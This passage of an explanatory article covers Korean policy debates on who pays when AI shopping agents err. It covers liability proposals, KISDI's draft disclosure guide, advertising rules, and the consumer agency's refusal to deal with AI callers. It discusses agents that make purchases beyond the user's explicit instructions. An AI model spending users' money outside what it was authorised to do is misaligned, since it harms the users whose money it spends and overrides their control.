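If a company's breach of the Act harms someone, the company has to prove that it wasn't at fault. This makes a claim over leaked data easier to win than an ordinary negligence claim, but it doesn't help a user whose room was missing a level.

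### What officials have proposed

Park Tae-woong, who heads the public-sector group of Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, argued at a conference on 12 November that companies shouldn't escape responsibility just because they had disclosed the use of AI or the user had pressed a confirmation button, iNews24 reports. Park said that the agent's provider and the payment company should be liable first when an agent makes a purchase outside the user's explicit instructions, but that no such arrangement existed.

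This would let the user who asked only for a comparison get their money back. OpenAI and the payment company could then work out which of them should bear the cost. That seems fair, because OpenAI can make its agent more reliable and the user can't.

Making the payment company also answer first is harder to justify, since it normally sees a valid payment and not the instruction behind it. It might respond by refusing all payments from agents. Some customers would also falsely claim that their agents had acted alone. Park's other proposals would help with both problems. Agents would have a verifiable identity and keep a record of their actions, and users would know immediately when an agent did something they hadn't asked for and could stop it.

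Park's rule wouldn't help the user who booked the one-level room themselves after bad advice, because the Dot never made a purchase. It also might not help someone who told a Dot to book a two-level room and got a one-level room. OpenAI could argue that the Dot followed the instruction but got a detail wrong, while the user could argue that a one-level room was outside the instruction.

At the same conference, the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government-funded research institute, presented a draft guide to protecting people who use agents. It would have companies explain eight things:

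- what the agent does and how far its authority extends
- which actions are automatic and when the user has to approve
- which personal data and outside services it uses
- what it has done and changed
- how to change its permissions or stop it
- how it makes decisions and recommendations
- its limits and what users should check themselves
- how to object and seek redress

OpenAI already explains some of these, such as when a Dot needs approval. Better information about how Dots choose products, and whether payment affects those choices, would be especially useful. But a guide alone can't make anyone refund the 240,000 won. Cho Sung-eun, the researcher who presented it, said that when it's unclear who is responsible, the user ends up bearing the responsibility.

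KISDI is discussing the guide's policy use with the Korea Media Communications Commission, but Cho didn't expect it to be ready this year.

Companies may also need pressure to handle complaints well. The government runs a platform where people can report harm from generative AI, including privacy violations and false information about medicines. Companies did not answer three in four of the reports it passed on to them, according to 박 (2026), *생성형AI 위험 제보 387건...사업자 4곳 중 3곳은 '무응답'*.

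The Fair Trade Commission has so far concentrated on advertising. In October it published a draft guideline on advertisements that don't disclose that the person recommending a product is AI-generated, and on products whose makers exaggerate their use of AI (이, 2026, *‘AI생성 의사’ 표시 없이 쓰면 거짓·과장 광고*). The comment period ended on 11 November. The Commission plans to check advertisements featuring AI-generated people next year. In its survey, 74.5% of consumers wanted a clear label on such advertisements, and 63.5% wanted AI services to explain their possible errors and limits in plain language.

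The Commission is extending existing law. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) notes in *공정거래 관점에서 본 「추천·보증 등에 관한 표시·광고심사지침」 개정안 행정예고* that an earlier proposal on virtual people relied on the current advertising act instead of a new law for AI. The same approach could work quickly if a Dot recommended a room because the lodging had paid for the recommendation. It is less suited to a Dot that misreads a listing, because that mistake isn't advertising.

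A broader study of the AI services market may eventually lead to rules on agents. BKL's *KFTC Launches a Fact-Finding Survey on AI Services Market* (2026) reports that the Commission began surveying companies on 21 May and planned to survey consumers from July and publish a report on competition within the year.

For now, consumers can't have the agent that made the mistake handle their official complaint. The Korea Consumer Agency will no longer discuss redress cases with AI assistants that phone on a consumer's behalf, 이데일리 reported on 7 December. The agency finds it hard to confirm that the consumer has authorised the assistant, or that what it says reflects the consumer's wishes. The refusal makes sense for settlement negotiations, because an agent that accepted 50,000 won for the 240,000-won room might give up the rest of the user's claim. But the agency also refuses to discuss a case's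 progress with an assistant, which makes less sense because a one-time code sent to the consumer's phone could make that reasonably safe.
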